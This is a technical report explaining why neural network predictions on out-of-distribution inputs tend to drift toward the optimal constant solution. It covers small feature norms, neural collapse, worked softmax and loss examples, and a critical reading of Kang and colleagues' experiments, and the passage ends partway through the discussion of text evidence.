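# Reversion toward the optimal constant solution and the small feature norms of unfamiliar inputs

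## Background: features, biases and unfamiliar inputs

A trained neural network returns an answer for any input of the right shape, including inputs that look nothing like its training data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reported a regularity in these answers, which many researchers had expected to be erratic. As inputs move further from the training data, predictions often drift toward one fixed output, close to the best single prediction the network could make without using the input. The paper calls that prediction the optimal constant solution (OCS) and the drift "reversion to the OCS". It attributes the drift to the small internal signals that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce, which leave the output to be determined mostly by constants stored in the network.

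### Layers, features and softmax

A basic neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a list of constants called biases, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. A common choice for that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, write out the recursion in full; in slightly simpler notation it is

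$$h_k = \max(0,\; W_k h_{k-1} + b_k), \qquad h_0 = x,$$

where $x$ is the input (the pixel values of an image, say), $W_k$ holds the weights of layer $k$ and $b_k$ its biases. Training adjusts weights and biases together so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how far the predictions lie from the right answers. Afterwards both stay fixed. The difference that matters here is that the weights multiply whatever arrives from the layer below, while the biases go in unchanged for every input.

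The vector $h_k$ is the feature vector, or representation, of the input at layer $k$. "Feature" alone means the vector at the last layer before the output, written $h$. The feature norm $\lVert h \rVert$ is the Euclidean length of $h$.

In a classifier the output layer computes $z = Wh + b$, with one entry per class. These entries are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

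$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The class with the largest logit gets the largest probability, and that largest probability is what the literature usually means by the network's "confidence".

A toy classifier with three classes (cat, dog and horse) shows how the feature norm affects confidence. Its features have two dimensions, and each class has a weight vector of length 1, with the three vectors pointing 120 degrees apart. The biases are zero for now. A feature of length 6 that points in the cat direction gives logits of 6, −3 and −3, and softmax puts more than 99.9 percent on cat. If the feature shrinks to length 1 without changing direction, cat gets 69 percent. At length 0.2 it gets 40 percent, and at length zero each class gets a third.

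If the cat class now has a bias of 1 and the other two stay at zero, a feature of length 6 along the dog direction still yields over 99.9 percent for dog, so the bias hardly matters. With a feature of length zero, only the biases determine the output, so every image that produces such a feature gets 58 percent for cat and 21 percent for each of the others.

Each class's logit depends on the angle between the feature and that class's weight vector as well as on the feature's length. In a space with more dimensions than the sheet of paper, a long feature could be at right angles to all three weight vectors, and its logits would then equal the biases, as they do for a zero feature.

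### Familiar classes under new conditions, and new classes

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and in-distribution otherwise. The term OOD covers two situations that raise different problems.

In covariate shift, the inputs look different from the training data but belong to the same classes. For example, a network trained on photographs of cats might receive sketches or blurred images of cats. Formally, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while the rule linking inputs to labels, $P(y \mid x)$, does not. Each input still has a correct label. Kang and colleagues work in this setting. In semantic shift, as *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines it, the inputs belong to classes absent from training. A network trained on cats, dogs and horses has no correct label to give a truck, so the most one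 can ask is that its output indicate that the truck belongs to none of these classes. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, treat detecting such new classes as a separate task from detecting low-level changes in the image.

Benchmarks often mix new classes with changed conditions. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) give the example of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and tested on pictures from the Places dataset, where both the classes and the look of the images differ. They separate the two by testing for new classes with ImageNet categories the network never saw, and for changed conditions with corrupted or restyled pictures of the categories it knows.

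Papers also differ in what they call out-of-distribution (OOD). *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) counts a familiar class under changed conditions as in-distribution, so flagging a blurred cat as OOD is an error by its definition, whereas Kang and colleagues would call the same picture OOD. This report uses OOD for both new classes and familiar classes under changed conditions. The distinction still matters for weighing the evidence, because most measurements of feature norms use new classes, while the reversion experiments mostly use familiar classes under changed conditions.

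### Neural collapse and the active subspace

The three arrows at 120 degrees are close to what trained classifiers converge to. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three families of image networks on seven datasets and continued after the training error reached zero. The features of each class gathered around their class mean. After subtracting the average over all training examples, the class means approached equal lengths and equal angles, as far apart as the number of classes allows. The weight vectors lined up with these centered means, and the classifier came to pick the class with the nearest mean. This geometry is called neural collapse. With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two centered means tends to $-1/(C-1)$. For three classes this is $-1/2$, or 120 degrees, so the means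 sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call the set of directions that the centered class means span the active subspace. For three classes it is the plane of the triangle, even if the full feature space has hundreds of dimensions, and a feature can stick out of that plane without favoring any class. (They define a class as OOD when its average feature is at right angles to the active subspace, a much narrower use of the term than the one above.) The middle of the triangle is the average training feature, which need not be the zero vector, so a feature can lie near the middle and still have a large norm.

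Full collapse takes prolonged training, but networks show the tendency well before that. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, Liu and Qin (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared its features for CIFAR-10 test photographs with those for SVHN, a set of street-view house numbers. Throughout training, the CIFAR-10 features, after centering, aligned more closely with the weight vector of the predicted class than the SVHN features did.

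### Two beliefs about confidence

For years, two findings about unfamiliar inputs seemed to conflict. The first was that networks are confidently wrong on them. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) used an evolutionary algorithm to produce images that a network would label with high confidence. For a network trained on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced images that looked like static to people but that the network labeled as digits with 99.99 percent confidence. A network trained on ImageNet was harder to fool. After 20,000 generations of evolving raw pixels, the median confidence was only about 22 percent, though 45 of the thousand classes did yield images above 99 percent. Images built from regular, repeating patterns reached a median of 88 percent.

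These pictures were selected by a search for high-confidence predictions. They prove that unfamiliar inputs can produce such predictions, but they are weak evidence of how a network responds to unfamiliar inputs that nobody has tuned against it.

The belief also drew on work about calibration, the match between a network's stated probabilities and how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the networks of their day were poorly calibrated, although researchers in 2005 had found networks to be well calibrated. Poor calibration is a separate problem from overconfidence on unfamiliar inputs, since a network can be overconfident on ordinary inputs too. The finding is also dated. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found that the newest image models of their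 time were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, and that their calibration worsened less under distribution shift than that of earlier generations. Hein and colleagues proved that ReLU networks become arbitrarily confident far enough from the data.

The other finding came from Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They took ordinary trained classifiers, fed them familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and recorded the largest softmax probability for each. Unfamiliar inputs tended to get lower values. The usual measure of how well such a score separates two groups is the AUROC: the chance that a randomly chosen familiar input scores higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with 50 percent for guessing. A selection of their results, all in percent:

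| Familiar inputs | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Mean confidence on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | SUN scenes | 95 | 72 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | SUN scenes | 91 | 56 |
| MNIST digits | Omniglot handwritten characters | 96 | 86 |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 90 | 91 |
| IMDB film reviews | Customer reviews of products | 95 | 62 |
| 15 newsgroup subjects | 5 held-out subjects | 75 | 65 |
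| *Wall Street Journal* text | Weblogs | 61 | 93 |

The noise row shows that confidence on unfamiliar inputs can be far too high in absolute terms and still be lower than on familiar ones. The digit classifier assigns pure noise to some digit with 91 percent confidence, but the score still separates noise from digits 90 percent of the time because real digits score even higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the inflated confidence to the exponential in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. The weakest result is for weblogs, which they note are unusually close to the training distribution.

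The last column also shows that although softmax confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs, in these experiments it often stays well above its minimum, which limits what the finding can support. The film-review classifier chooses between two labels, so its confidence of 62 percent is not far above the minimum of 50. The CIFAR-100 classifier has a hundred labels, so an even spread would put 1 percent on each, but its mean confidence is 56 percent.

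*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and says their baseline score was still not trivial to beat five years later. It was less clear why the score worked. Kang and colleagues saw the drop in confidence as one case of a wider pattern that would also appear in regression, where there is no softmax.

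### Shorter feature vectors

Researchers who looked at the layer before the output repeatedly found that unfamiliar inputs tended to have smaller feature norms. In *Reducing Network Agnostophobia*, Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) trained a digit classifier on MNIST with a two-dimensional feature layer, so that they could plot each input's features as a point, and then tested it on handwritten Devanagari characters. The digits formed lobes stretching away from the origin, and the unknown characters often had shorter feature vectors. However, the two groups overlapped considerably, and most of the Devanagari characters still received a high softmax score for some digit.

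Wang and colleagues found the same ordering for CIFAR-10 and for CUB, a dataset of bird species, after projecting the features to two dimensions. They investigated this because detection scores that retain information about feature length, such as the largest raw logit, had slightly outperformed softmax confidence across their small-scale benchmarks, with an average AUROC of 92.5 against 91.6. This small gain is weak evidence about the mechanism, though it is in the expected direction. *DAVIS* (2026) found that in most individual feature dimensions, the mean, spread and maximum of the activations were all higher for familiar inputs.

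Training can lower the loss on familiar examples simply by making their features longer, which might explain why unfamiliar inputs have smaller feature norms. Park, Chai and colleagues tested this explanation in *Understanding the Feature Norm for Out-of-Distribution Detection* using weight decay, a standard penalty that keeps weights small. Feature norms fell overall, but the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs remained.

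Nearly all of these comparisons involve new classes. Kang and colleagues instead altered inputs from classes the network had learned, rotating MNIST digits and adding noise to CIFAR-10 photographs. The signal in the later layers shrank for these inputs too, and shrank further as the rotation or noise increased.

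## The optimal constant solution and the four claims made about it

Suppose a network had to give the same output for every input. Some outputs would still do better than others on the training data, and the OCS is the best of them. Kang and colleagues define it as

$$f^*_{\text{constant}} = \arg\min_{f \in \mathbb{R}^m} \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(f, y_i),$$

where $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the training labels, $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss and $m$ is the number of outputs. Neither the inputs nor the network's weights appear in the formula. Anyone who has the labels and the loss can compute the OCS before training starts, so the hypothesis names in advance the point that the outputs should approach. (An earlier version of the work, *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously in High Dimensions*, used the name "optimal input-independent solution".)

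*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) points out that the OCS is "optimal only among constants". A trained network that uses its inputs will normally have a far lower training loss.

### The OCS for three losses

Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct class. Let $q_c$ be the share of training labels in class $c$. A constant prediction $p$ then has the average loss

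$$-\sum_c q_c \log p_c \;=\; -\sum_c q_c \log q_c \;+\; \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $p$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is never negative and equals zero only when $p = q$. The OCS is therefore the label marginal. If 50, 30 and 20 percent of the labels fall in three classes, predicting those shares gives an average loss of 1.03 per example (with natural logarithms). The average loss is 1.10 for an even three-way split and 2.65 for a prediction that puts 99 percent on the first class and half a percent on each of the others.

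For a classifier, the optimal constant solution (OCS) is a unique distribution, the label marginal. Many logit vectors produce it, because adding the same number to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

For squared error, with $\bar y$ as the mean label, the average loss splits in a similar way:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (f - y_i)^2 \;=\; (f - \bar y)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2.$$

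Only the first term depends on $f$, and it is zero when $f = \bar y$, so the OCS is the mean label. If a network learns to estimate age from photographs of three people aged 20, 30 and 70, its OCS is 40, even though none of them is 40.

The third loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, for networks that output a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ instead of a single number. Up to constants it is

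$$\mathcal{L} = \log \sigma^2 + \frac{(y - \mu)^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The best constant $\mu$ is again the mean label. With $\mu$ set to that value, the average loss is $\log \sigma^2 + S/\sigma^2$, where $S$ is the variance of the labels. Its derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ is $1/\sigma^2 - S/\sigma^4$, which is zero at $\sigma^2 = S$. The OCS is therefore the mean and variance of the labels. For the three people above, the mean is 40 years and the standard deviation is about 21.6 years.

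The appendix of Kang and colleagues mistakenly sets the standard deviation $\sigma$ equal to the variance $S$. For the three ages, this would give a standard deviation of 467 years and an average loss of 12.3, compared with 7.1 for the correct value. The appendix also omits the minus sign from the cross-entropy loss. Neither error affects the definition of the OCS.

### From a confident prediction to the constant

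The 50/30/20 labels also show how a prediction can move toward the OCS. Suppose the three output biases equal the logarithms of the label shares (−0.69, −1.20 and −1.61). When the input adds nothing to the logits, softmax undoes the logarithms and returns 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

Now suppose a familiar image adds 4, 0 and −1 to the three logits, and that as the image becomes more distorted, these numbers all shrink toward zero by the same factor.

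| Scale of the input signal | Logits | First class | Second class | Third class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.31, −1.20, −2.61 | 0.99 | 0.01 | less than 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.31, −1.20, −1.86 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 0 | −0.69, −1.20, −1.61 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

If $s$ is the scale and $a_c$ is the signal for class $c$, the probability of class $c$ is proportional to $q_c\, e^{s a_c}$. The factor $e^{s a_c}$ multiplies the label share $q_c$ and goes to 1 for every class as $s$ falls to zero.

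The image in the table belongs to the most common class, so only the confidence changes. If an image of the third class adds −1, 0 and 4 to the logits, the third class starts with a probability of 0.96. At a quarter of the signal, the third class has 0.44 and the first has 0.32. Below a scale of about 0.18, the first class becomes more likely than the third, and at zero both images get the same probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. So when label shares are unequal, reversion can change which class the network picks and can raise the probability of the most common class.

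The biases in this example were chosen to have the right values. Trained networks learn their biases, and Kang and colleagues found that the constants left in these networks without an input signal are also close to the OCS.

### Other defaults that resemble the OCS

A uniform distribution over the classes equals the label marginal only if every class has the same number of training examples. Many image benchmarks, including CIFAR-10, are balanced in this way, so on them a drift toward uniform probabilities is the same as a drift toward the OCS.

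When the uniform distribution and the label marginal differ, each is the best prediction for a different problem. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) asked what a classifier should predict for an input outside its training domain if the correct label could be anything, even one chosen by an adversary. For a broad family of losses that includes cross-entropy, the answer is the uniform distribution. In the three-class example, its loss is 1.10 whatever the label is, while the label marginal's loss is 1.61 if the label is the third class. The marginal does better if the unfamiliar inputs have roughly the same mix of labels as the training data, as in the usual covariate-shift experiment. If the mix reverses to 20/30/50, the marginal's average loss rises to 1.30, which is worse than the uniform prediction's 1.10.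 Liu and colleagues call the uniform strategy conservative and note that a non-uniform prediction can be sensible when an unfamiliar class is related to a familiar one, as pickup trucks are to trucks.

The label marginal is also perfectly calibrated when the label mix is the same as in training, even though it uses no information about the individual input. A class given 50 percent probability, for example, is correct half the time. An OCS can look confident. If 99 of every 100 training labels are "legitimate transaction", the OCS gives that label a probability of 99 percent.

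The OCS is also easy to confuse with an output of zero. Zero logits give uniform probabilities, so a zero output is an OCS when the classes are balanced. In regression, the two can differ greatly. Kang and colleagues trained some networks to predict the reward for each of several actions on CIFAR-10. The reward was 1 for naming the correct class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Any given class is correct for one image in ten, so the average reward for naming it is (1 − 9 × 4)/10, or −3.5. The OCS is therefore −3.5 for each of the ten classes and 0 for abstaining, which is neither zero nor uniform.

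The OCS also differs from a random guess because it is the same for every input. Under the 50/30/20 marginal, always choosing the most probable class is right half the time, while drawing a class at random with those probabilities is right only 38 percent of the time.

The closest relative of the OCS comes from Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process is a regression method that starts from a prior, an assumed average level and spread for the unknown function, and revises it near the data points. *Optimising Inflationary Features the Bayesian Way* (2021) states that when the distance to the nearest data point is much greater than the distance over which function values are correlated, the data do not inform the prediction, which returns to the prior mean with the prior width as its uncertainty. *Quantifying the Quark Gluon Plasma* (2021) uses the common name for this effect, mean-reversion,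 and plots an example with fifteen training points and a prior mean of zero.

The user decides whether that prior mean equals the OCS. According to scikit-learn's *Gaussian Processes*, the library's prior mean can be set to zero or to the mean of the training data, and only the second matches the OCS for squared error. A more fundamental difference is that the user of a Gaussian process chooses the default, and choosing a local correlation function guarantees that predictions return to it. Nobody specifies the OCS in an ordinary neural network, and no general theorem guarantees that its predictions will revert to the OCS.

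### Why a rising variance matters

Softmax confidence might drop on unfamiliar inputs because the outputs get smaller, which is a simpler explanation than reversion to the OCS. Smaller logits give flatter probabilities, which look exactly like reversion when the classes are balanced. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that this would account for their cross-entropy examples.

Kang and colleagues use the Gaussian loss to distinguish reversion to the OCS from a simple shrinking of the outputs. A network that estimates ages might output 30 years with a standard deviation of 4 for a clear photograph. If an unfamiliar photograph merely halved these outputs, the network would predict 15 years with a standard deviation of 2, which implies greater certainty. Reversion to the OCS would instead raise the standard deviation, because ages across the whole training set vary much more than the network's usual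 margin of error. In the networks they trained with this loss on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the predicted variance rose as the shift increased.

How much a rise in variance counts as evidence depends on how the network encodes the variance. In Kang and colleagues' notation, the network outputs the standard deviation itself, and the argument works as described. Many implementations instead output its logarithm, to keep the standard deviation positive. A logarithm that shrinks to zero gives a standard deviation of 1, which is an increase if the usual value is 0.2. If the labels have also been rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, as is common, outputs that shrink to zero would encode exactly the OCS. A rise in variance is therefore strongest as evidence when the OCS is far from the prediction that all-zero outputs would encode and the predictions approach the OCS anyway. The reward networks,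 with their value of −3.5, provide a test of that kind and have no variance to encode.

### Four separate claims

Discussions of reversion to the OCS tend to run together four claims:

1. As inputs become more OOD, the network's outputs converge to a constant.
2. That constant is the OCS.
3. The features of the inputs shrink.
4. The shrinkage causes the convergence.

Outputs can converge to a constant unrelated to the OCS. *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (Dakhmouche and Gorji, 2025) analyzes networks with one input, one output and an S-shaped activation function (sigmoid or tanh) instead of ReLU. It proves that the output approaches a constant exponentially fast on each side of the training interval. Intuitively, far from the data, the first-layer units are at the flat ends of their curves, so the later layers receive nearly the same numbers for every input. The constants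 on the two sides can differ, and the proof does not relate them to the average of the training labels.

In one such case, Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network with 64 hidden units to reproduce $x^2$ for inputs between −3 and 3. The mean label over that range is 3 and the largest is 9, yet beyond the range the output leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The features did not vanish either, because sigmoid units saturate at 0 or 1 and the hidden layer settled into a fixed pattern of zeros and ones. Kang and colleagues limit their hypothesis to high-dimensional inputs, so this result does not contradict it, but it shows that a flat response far from the data is not enough to establish reversion to the OCS.

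The distinction has a parallel in research on how networks learn. Rubruck, Bauer and colleagues (2024), in *Early learning of the optimal constant solution in neural networks and humans*, found that networks pass through the OCS early in training, before they learn to tell inputs apart. They checked separately whether the outputs were the same for every input (which they call indifference) and whether the average output was close to the OCS. Both checks are necessary. A classifier that predicts every training example correctly with full confidence reproduces the labels, so its average output also equals the label marginal, but its individual outputs are far from constant.

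A network can also reach the OCS with long features. If a long feature is orthogonal to all the weight vectors, the output depends only on the biases, and it is exactly the OCS when those biases equal the logarithms of the label shares. Whether the signal counts as small therefore depends on where it is measured. Kang and colleagues mainly measure $W\phi$, a layer's input after multiplication by the weights, which is zero in this example however long the feature is.

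Features can shrink without changing the prediction much. If the norm of a feature along the cat direction falls from 12 to 6, the classifier still gives cat a probability of more than 99.9 percent. Softmax probabilities change noticeably only once the gaps between logits are down to a few units. Regression is more sensitive because, with a linear output layer, halving the feature's norm without changing its direction halves the distance between the output and the bias.

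The causal claim is the hardest to establish, because features can shrink and outputs can converge at the same time without the first causing the second. Suppose a familiar cat image produces a feature of length 6, while an unfamiliar image produces one of length 5 that is also at right angles to the weight vectors. The norm is smaller, but the output has reached the constant entirely because of the change in direction. One way to check would be to stretch the feature back to its usual length and recompute the output. In the 50/30/20 example, multiplying the quarter-strength signal by four brings the first class back to 0.99, whereas stretching the feature at right angles to the weights leaves the output unchanged.

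Kang and colleagues ran a related test at the other extreme. They set the signal at a late layer to zero and found that the remaining layers produced something close to the OCS. This shows what the network would output if the signal vanished, but determining how close real unfamiliar inputs come to that condition requires the norm measurements.

Shrinkage can cause convergence to the wrong constant. Rocha and colleagues also fitted $x^2$ with fifteen networks that used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that fades to zero for large negative values. The outputs of fourteen networks grew without bound on both sides. In the fifteenth, the worst fit among the networks of its size, every input weight was positive after training, so for large negative inputs all the hidden units faded to zero and the output converged to the output bias. The vanishing features clearly produce this constant, but nothing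 forces the bias to equal the mean label.

### The direction of explanation

Kang and colleagues attribute the reversion to small features, not the other way around. A network computes its output from the features, so within a single prediction the output cannot affect them. Small features make the output nearly the same for all sufficiently unfamiliar inputs, and the network's leftover constants determine what that output is. The predictions therefore revert to the OCS only if those constants are close to it. Otherwise, the predictions would still converge, but to a different output.

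Two proposals explain why the norms are small. Kang and colleagues propose that the representations of unfamiliar inputs overlap less with the directions the weight matrices amplify, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. Liu and Qin base their explanation on neural collapse. In their view, training moves the features of familiar classes away from the origin as it spreads the classes apart, but it doesn't do this for unfamiliar inputs, which were not part of training. The two proposals could both be partly right. Even if both are wrong, the later steps are unaffected, because small features would leave the biases to determine the output whatever made them small.

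## Do predictions move toward the constant? Images, text and regression

Two of the claims about reversion concern only a network's outputs. The first is that the outputs converge to a constant as inputs become more OOD, and the second is that this constant is the OCS. Testing these claims requires a trained network, a series of increasingly unfamiliar inputs and a way to measure how far each prediction lies from the OCS. Kang and colleagues began with small demonstrations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and then ran a larger study with eight training datasets.

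### Rotated digits and noisy photographs

The demonstrations used networks trained on upright digits and clean photographs. Each test set held a single class, either sixes rotated by increasing angles or automobiles with increasing noise. The average prediction over the test set moved closer to the OCS as the rotation or noise increased. For the classifiers, this meant that the average prediction was spread over all ten classes instead of peaking at "six" or "automobile".

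They repeated the exercise with the Gaussian loss, treating the class label as a number. If the labels run from 0 to 9 and are equally common, the OCS has a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of about 2.9. Automobiles are class 1 in CIFAR-10, so full reversion to the OCS would raise their predicted mean, while shrinking toward zero would lower it. The plotted predictions approached the OCS here too.

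These plots show averages, which can move toward the constant even when individual predictions don't. If the network confidently assigned ten distorted sixes to ten different digits, the average would be an even split, just as if it had been unsure about every image. Rotation results are also hard to interpret near 180 degrees, because an upside-down six looks like a nine, so a confident "nine" is a sensible answer to a familiar shape.

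### The eight-dataset study

The larger study covers more kinds of data and includes shifts that arise without anyone adding noise.

| Training data | Unfamiliar inputs | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | The same classes under synthetic corruptions of varying strength (CIFAR-10-C) | ResNet20 |
| ImageNet, cut to 200 classes | Renditions in other styles (ImageNet-R) and sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | ResNet50 |
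| OfficeHome product pictures | Photos, clip art and art | ResNet50 |
| BREEDS living-17 | The same classes, different subclasses | ResNet18 |
| BREEDS non-living-26 | The same classes, different subclasses | ResNet18 |
| Amazon reviews | Misclassified reviews by other users | DistilBERT |
| SkinLesionPixels | Skin images from another country | ResNet34 |
| UTKFace portraits | The same kind of portrait under increasing blur | VGG-style network |

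ResNet and VGG are families of convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters. DistilBERT is a compressed version of BERT, a language model built on the transformer architecture. The BREEDS shift is the least obvious in the table. It is like training a network to recognize dogs using some breeds and then testing it on others.

Kang and colleagues used the six datasets with class labels for both an ordinary classifier, trained with cross-entropy loss, and the reward predictor described earlier, which uses squared error. For the two datasets with numerical labels, lesion size and age, they used networks with the Gaussian loss. They trained every network five times and showed the spread between runs as error bars. The baseline for each comparison was held-out examples from the training distribution.

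As test sets became easier to tell apart from the training data, predictions moved closer to the OCS. This trend held fairly consistently across losses, architectures and types of shift. It also appeared in the OfficeHome, skin-lesion and portrait networks, which were trained without weight decay, so it does not seem to need an explicit penalty on large weights.

Kang and colleagues describe the correlation as strong, but they present the results as plots without a table of values, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. They also found exceptions, including adversarial images and portraits with impulse noise. Kang, Setlur and colleagues qualified the claim in the title of a 2023 workshop version, *Deep Neural Networks Extrapolate Cautiously (Most of the Time)*, while the only qualification in the conference title is "Tend To".

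### Scoring how unfamiliar a test set is

To rank the test sets, Kang and colleagues trained a separate, simple classifier to tell test inputs from training inputs. For images, the procedure had three steps:

1. Run images from both sets through a ResNet18 already trained on ImageNet, and keep the features.
2. Train a linear classifier on these features to identify which set an image came from, using equal numbers from each.
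3. Apply the classifier to images from the test set, and average the probability it assigns to "test set".

That average is the OOD score, which is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly. For reviews, a DistilBERT classifier did both the feature extraction and the classification.

The image score does not depend on the confidence of the network under study, which is a strength of this design. If Kang and colleagues had used that network's uncertainty to decide which images were unfamiliar, the trend would have been nearly circular.

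But the score measures how easily a classifier can tell two datasets apart, not how strange the individual inputs are. Kang and colleagues give the example of a test set that is a subset of the training data with one type of feature. The network would probably handle it well, but the score would be high. In the case of unrotated sixes, every test image is a six, compared with one in ten training images, so with equal numbers from each set, a given six is ten times as likely to have come from the test set. A classifier that recognized sixes perfectly and ignored everything else would therefore give the test set a score of about 0.91, although every image in it is an ordinary digit.

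A faint watermark on every test picture could have the same effect. The score also cannot rise above 1, so once a corruption is strong enough for perfect separation, making it stronger does not raise the score.

Kang and colleagues wanted the score to indicate how badly a network would generalize to the test set, and they report that it generally did for their datasets. This makes the score more credible, but it also means that the test sets it rates as more unfamiliar tend to be harder. A trend across these test sets therefore cannot show whether predictions revert because the inputs are unfamiliar or because they are hard.

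### Measuring the distance to the OCS

For classifiers, the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the network's predicted distribution $p$ to the label marginal. Kang and colleagues computed it for each input and then averaged. When all $K$ classes are equally common, the formula reduces to

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \text{uniform}) = \log K - H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the prediction, a measure of how spread out it is. With ten classes, a prediction of 99 percent for one class and an even split of the rest has a distance of 2.22. At 90 percent the distance is 1.76, at 50 percent it is 0.51, and an even split over all ten classes has a distance of zero.

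This measure solves the problem of the ten confident sixes, because each prediction's distance from the OCS would be close to the maximum of 2.30, and so would the average distance. The formula also implies that, on balanced data, a shrinking distance to the OCS is the same as rising entropy, so the balanced classification results can add little to Hendrycks and Gimpel's finding about confidence.

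The reward networks are more informative. For these, Kang and colleagues used squared distance. A perfect prediction on CIFAR-10 assigns 1 to the correct class, −4 to the other nine and 0 to abstaining, while the OCS assigns −3.5 to every class and 0 to abstaining. The squared distance between them is

$$(1 + 3.5)^2 + 9 \times (-4 + 3.5)^2 = 22.5.$$

If the outputs shrank to zero, their squared distance from the OCS would be $10 \times 3.5^2 = 122.5$, more than five times that of a network that classified every image perfectly. The reward networks' predictions instead moved closer to the OCS.

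For the Gaussian networks, the distance mixes the predicted mean with the predicted standard deviation. The divergence is

$$\log\frac{\sigma^*}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \mu^*)^2}{2\sigma^{*2}} - \frac{1}{2},$$

with $\mu^*$ and $\sigma^*$ as the OCS. Take the three people aged 20, 30 and 70, whose OCS is a mean of 40 with a standard deviation of 21.6. A prediction of 30 years with a standard deviation of 4 has a distance of 1.31. Moving the mean all the way to 40 lowers the distance only to 1.20. Doubling the standard deviation to 8 and leaving the mean alone lowers it to 0.67. A shrinking distance in regression can thus come almost entirely from wider stated uncertainty, and it does not prove that the predicted ages themselves moved toward the average.

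Kang and colleagues add that distances are comparable only between test sets with about the same mix of labels. With training label shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, a fully confident prediction has a distance of 0.69 for the most common class and 1.61 for the rarest. A perfect classifier's average distance is 1.03 on the training mix but 0.84 on a test set with shares of 80, 10 and 10 percent, even though its predictions are equally confident on both.

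Averaging also hides how reversion varies between inputs. If the average distance to the OCS halves, every prediction may have moved partway, or half of them may have reached the OCS while the rest did not move. In the second case, low confidence would not serve as a warning for half the inputs. The error bars do not distinguish these cases, because they describe variation between training runs.

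### Image classification

Most of the evidence comes from images, which make up five of the six classification datasets. Some of these datasets can show a trend better than others. CIFAR-10-C has corruptions at several strengths, and OfficeHome has three unfamiliar styles. The two BREEDS datasets each compare the familiar subclasses with only one group of unfamiliar ones, so they can show a difference but not whether predictions keep approaching the OCS as the shift grows.

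The synthetic and natural shifts also test different things. Noise destroys information, and once it has turned a photograph into static, the best possible prediction is the label marginal. A network that drifts toward the marginal under heavy noise is therefore behaving as an ideal predictor would. This is still notable, because the CIFAR-10 networks trained only on clean pictures, with random flips and crops, and nothing in their training rewarded caution on noisy ones.

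People recognize a sketch of a cat at once, however, so an ideal predictor would stay confident. When predictions for sketches move toward the OCS, lost information cannot be the whole reason, and the movement must reflect something about the network. The natural shifts are therefore important to the hypothesis, even though there are few of them.

*A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that internal activations in ImageNet networks of three architectures separated the classes less well for OOD images. This is consistent with outputs that depend less on the input's class, but it doesn't show whether those outputs approach the OCS.

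### Text

The evidence from text is much more limited. It comes from one dataset, Amazon reviews, where the network predicts the star rating. The distribution shift comes from testing on reviewers absent from the training data. Kang and colleagues then amplified this shift by keeping only the unfamiliar reviews that the network misclassified.

Selecting only the mistakes is a serious weakness because networks tend to be less confident when they are wrong, as Hendrycks and Gimpel also found. The selected predictions will therefore usually have been closer to the OCS to begin with.

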